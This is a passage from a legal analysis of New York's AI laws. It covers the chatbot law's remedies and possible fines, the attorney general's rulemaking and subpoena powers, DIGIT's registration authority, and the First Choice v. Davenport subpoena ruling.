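The chatbot law's remedies include the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data." For a company that has spent heavily on training a model, losing it could be worse than a large fine. The Federal Trade Commission had already imposed a similar remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

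It is unclear when data would count as unlawfully obtained. Article 48 restricts features and doesn't generally forbid companies from collecting conversations. If a company kept a selfie after an age check and used it to train a model, that would be a fairly clear misuse, though the company might argue that it obtained the selfie lawfully. James might also argue that a company unlawfully obtained a child's confessions to a chatbot that pretended to be a friend, because it got them through an illegal feature. A judge would have to decide whether the remedy covers those confessions.

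Levy reported that a court could shut a chatbot down. The text allows orders against violations and any other relief the court considers proper, though it doesn't mention a shutdown. A narrower order would usually be enough, since the company could remove the illegal feature or restrict it to adults who have passed an age check.

Only the attorney general can sue under Article 48, so if James decides not to enforce part of it, nobody else can. BillTrack50's *NY S09051* (2026) lists a right to sue "responsible parties" in the bill's first version, but the legislature dropped it. The enacted text still defines "responsible party" as including any individual who controls a company's compliance, but it never uses the term again, so the definition is probably left over from that version. Families can still sue under other laws, as Adam Raine's did.

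### How large could a fine be?

The $25,000 maximum is per violation, but Article 48 doesn't define a violation. Suppose a company knows that 1,000 of its New York users are minors, and its chatbot flatters each of them 20 times. The table compares the largest possible penalty under three ways of counting violations. The last column applies the older consumer law's $5,000 limit, from the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), to the same counts.

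| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum at $25,000 each | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the flattery feature at all | 1 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Each minor who receives it | 1,000 | $25 million | $5 million |
| Each flattering reply | 20,000 | $500 million | $100 million |

The counting method matters far more than the fivefold increase in the limit. The middle reading seems the most natural, because section 1801 makes it unlawful to provide unsafe features "to a covered user." James could argue for the last reading by pointing out that a feature can be unsafe "at any point" during an interaction.

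A court doesn't have to impose the maximum penalty, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines, but a company deciding whether to settle has to consider the worst case. The legislature could have reduced this uncertainty by capping the total penalty, as an older New York law does at $1,000. That cap would be useless against a large AI company, but the legislature could have set a higher one or defined what counts as a violation.

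Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that failed to report three separate incidents could owe up to $7 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 1.5% of a year's sales.

### Can she add to the list of restricted features?

Section 1800(8)(h) is the best example of a new power in either law. It lets the attorney general make a feature unlawful that the legislature didn't name, if the feature simulates companionship or deceives minors.

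The part of the attorney general's power that covers companionship features is fairly limited. She could probably use it to restrict a synthetic voice that sounds hurt when a child says goodbye, but not to stop chatbots from discussing immigration, because discussing a topic doesn't simulate a relationship.

The deception half is more open-ended because it isn't expressly limited to deception about being a machine, which another paragraph already covers. James might use it to restrict chatbot product recommendations that advertisers have secretly paid for, which many parents would welcome. A future attorney general might try to use the same words against answers about vaccines or elections that she considers misleading.

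The attorney general would first have to show that the answers came from a "design feature." A judge might also read paragraph (h) alongside the rest of the list, which is mostly about false intimacy and dangerous advice, and conclude that the legislature didn't authorize a general rule against misinformation. The First Amendment would be another obstacle. Still, the legislature could have prevented the dispute by limiting paragraph (h) to deception about what the chatbot is or how it relates to the user.

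New York's State Administrative Procedure Act requires the attorney general to publish a proposed regulation, explain its likely costs and benefits, and generally accept public comments for at least 60 days. If she then changes the proposal substantially, she must normally publish the revision and allow another 45 days for comments. She can adopt an emergency rule without waiting when public health, safety or general welfare requires it, but the rule lasts at most 90 days unless she renews it.

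The ordinary rulemaking process can be slow. Nearly two years passed between EFF's comments on the SAFE for Kids rules and the final rules. Commenters can't veto a rule, but their objections become part of the record that a court may examine.

A company can challenge a finished rule in state court, usually through an Article 78 proceeding. The judge decides whether the rule goes beyond the statute or lacks a rational basis, not whether it is the best policy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. In 2014, the same court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons.

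These cases would help a company less against a rule on simulated companionship, because the legislature expressly told the attorney general to identify such features. They would help more if she used the deception clause to settle a political controversy about what chatbots may tell teenagers.

Some supporters see the attorney general's role in writing the law as an advantage. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, praised the bill as written by lawmakers, advocates and the attorney general, "not by the industry it regulates." This addresses concerns about industry influence but not about concentrated power.

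### What DIGIT can do on its own

DIGIT can fine a company without first suing it. If a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also collect any unpaid share of DIGIT's operating costs from the developer. A year of these fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that qualifies.

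The ban on unregistered companies could matter more than the fine. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement and has paid its share. If a company persistently ignored the ban, James could ask a court to enforce it under section 63(12). But the act doesn't let DIGIT refuse a registration because it considers a model dangerous.

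DIGIT has more freedom in deciding what companies must disclose. The registration form must contain "all the information required by the office," in addition to the names, addresses, owners and contacts that the act lists. Section 1429 also lets DIGIT write regulations and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. An office doesn't need permission to consider requirements, so the natural reading is that DIGIT may impose them.

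DIGIT could use this power to collect more confidential information, but it could also use it to tell the public more. Section 1429 specifically mentions information about what happens after a critical safety incident, so DIGIT could try to require a developer to publish an account of an incident once the danger had passed. That would address part of the complaint about secret reports without a new statute. The act's confidentiality rules only exempt the reports from public-records requests, though a developer might argue that they conflict with such a requirement.

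If DIGIT decides that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as New York's, it can also let companies comply with the federal rule instead and send DIGIT copies of their reports.

### What the ASSET unit adds

James could use all her powers without the ASSET unit, but she needed people with time and technical knowledge. For example, to investigate whether a chatbot is designed to favor engagement over safety, her staff would have to know which training records and test results to request and how to interpret them.

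Many state governments lack that kind of capacity. In a November survey of state technology chiefs, reported by StateScoop, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey covered how states manage AI across government, not the work of attorneys general, but attorneys general need some of the same scarce experts.

A dedicated team also makes AI cases a priority, so its staff are unlikely to set aside a chatbot investigation for months because a landlord case has become urgent. Better expertise could make each subpoena narrower, since someone who understands the system is less likely to ask for everything, but the law doesn't guarantee this.

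### How a company can resist a subpoena

A company that thinks a subpoena is improper can ask a state judge to quash (cancel) or narrow it. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general normally has to ask a judge to order compliance. In Cetient's *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens, Inc. v. Lefkowitz*, the stores asked the court to quash or modify subpoenas issued under section 63(12), while the attorney general asked it to make the stores comply.

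The attorney general usually has the advantage in disputes over subpoenas. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), New York's highest court said that a judge should quash a subpoena only if it obviously can't uncover anything legitimate or if it seeks information that is utterly irrelevant to a proper inquiry. A company can't defeat an investigation just by denying that it broke the law. It may do better by asking for a narrower demand, such as a sample of conversations with the users' names removed.

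That kind of limit matters because neither AI law has a special rule about subpoenas for chat records. General privacy laws may restrict what a company can hand over, but a user might never learn that her records were demanded. Her privacy could then depend on whether the company was willing to pay to defend it.

### The New Jersey donor case

The Supreme Court strengthened one defense in April 2026. The case began in 2023, when Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers. He asked for donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026).

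Critics accused Platkin of using his investigative powers against speech he disliked. First Choice's executive director, Aimee Huber, said he had "targeted" the group with aggressive demands. In a statement published by Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group that represented First Choice, she objected to a government that harasses supporters "just because it disagrees with their message and their mission."

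Platkin said he was investigating possible deception. Good Morning America's *Supreme Court unanimously says anti-abortion pregnancy centers can fight subpoena* (2026) reports that he sought thousands of pages to determine whether the group had "engaged in deceptive or otherwise unlawful conduct." New Jersey said it wanted to contact a sample of donors to find out whether they had mistakenly believed the centers provided abortions. It denied that the subpoena had discouraged people from associating with the group.

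The concern about such demands extended beyond opponents of abortion. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union also backed First Choice.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court. They held that the demand for donor information had already injured its First Amendment rights, even though no state court had ordered First Choice to comply. The justices didn't decide whether the subpoena was unlawful or whether Platkin had acted out of hostility, and they sent the case back to the appeals court.

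In *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding called the ruling a "potentially powerful tool" for recipients of demands that burden speech or association. Under the ruling, a company that receives a sensitive subpoena from James may now be able to go to federal court before a New York state judge enforces it.

How much it helps would depend on what she asked for. A chatbot's safety tests would reveal little about anyone's beliefs or associations, but a demand for the names of everyone who had asked it about abortion or joining a militia would be much closer to the New Jersey case. Using a chatbot is different from joining or funding a group, so the comparison isn't exact, but people might well stop asking such questions if they expected the state to see their names.

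### Settlements and elections

The attorney general can't fine a company or order its algorithm destroyed on her own authority. Under every law in the first table, a judge has to approve the remedies if the case goes to judgment. Section 63(12), for instance, lets the court grant what she requests "or so much thereof as it may deem proper."

Many disputes may never reach that point. Instead of suing, the attorney general can accept an "assurance of discontinuance," a written promise to stop a practice. If the company breaks the promise, a court will presume that it violated the underlying law unless the company shows otherwise. A company facing an uncertain fine of up to $500 million might promise to remove a feature that a judge would have allowed. Frankel and colleagues add that settlements can require nationwide changes, so users in other states could lose the feature too.

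Section 63 restricts what the attorney general can do with settlement money. She generally can't agree to terms that let her office, the company or an outside group choose how to spend it, so she couldn't settle a chatbot case by directing the payment to an advocacy group that had supported the law.

Voters are the last check on the attorney general. New York elects its attorney general every four years, so the governor can't simply dismiss her. James announced the unit two weeks after the November 2026 election, and the next regular election for her office isn't until 2030. Elections can also encourage enforcement. Frankel and colleagues point out that AI harms are a popular issue and elected attorneys general have an incentive to act on them, sometimes before legal standards are settled. For example, voters who want chatbots kept away from children may reward lawsuits that civil-liberties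 groups fear.
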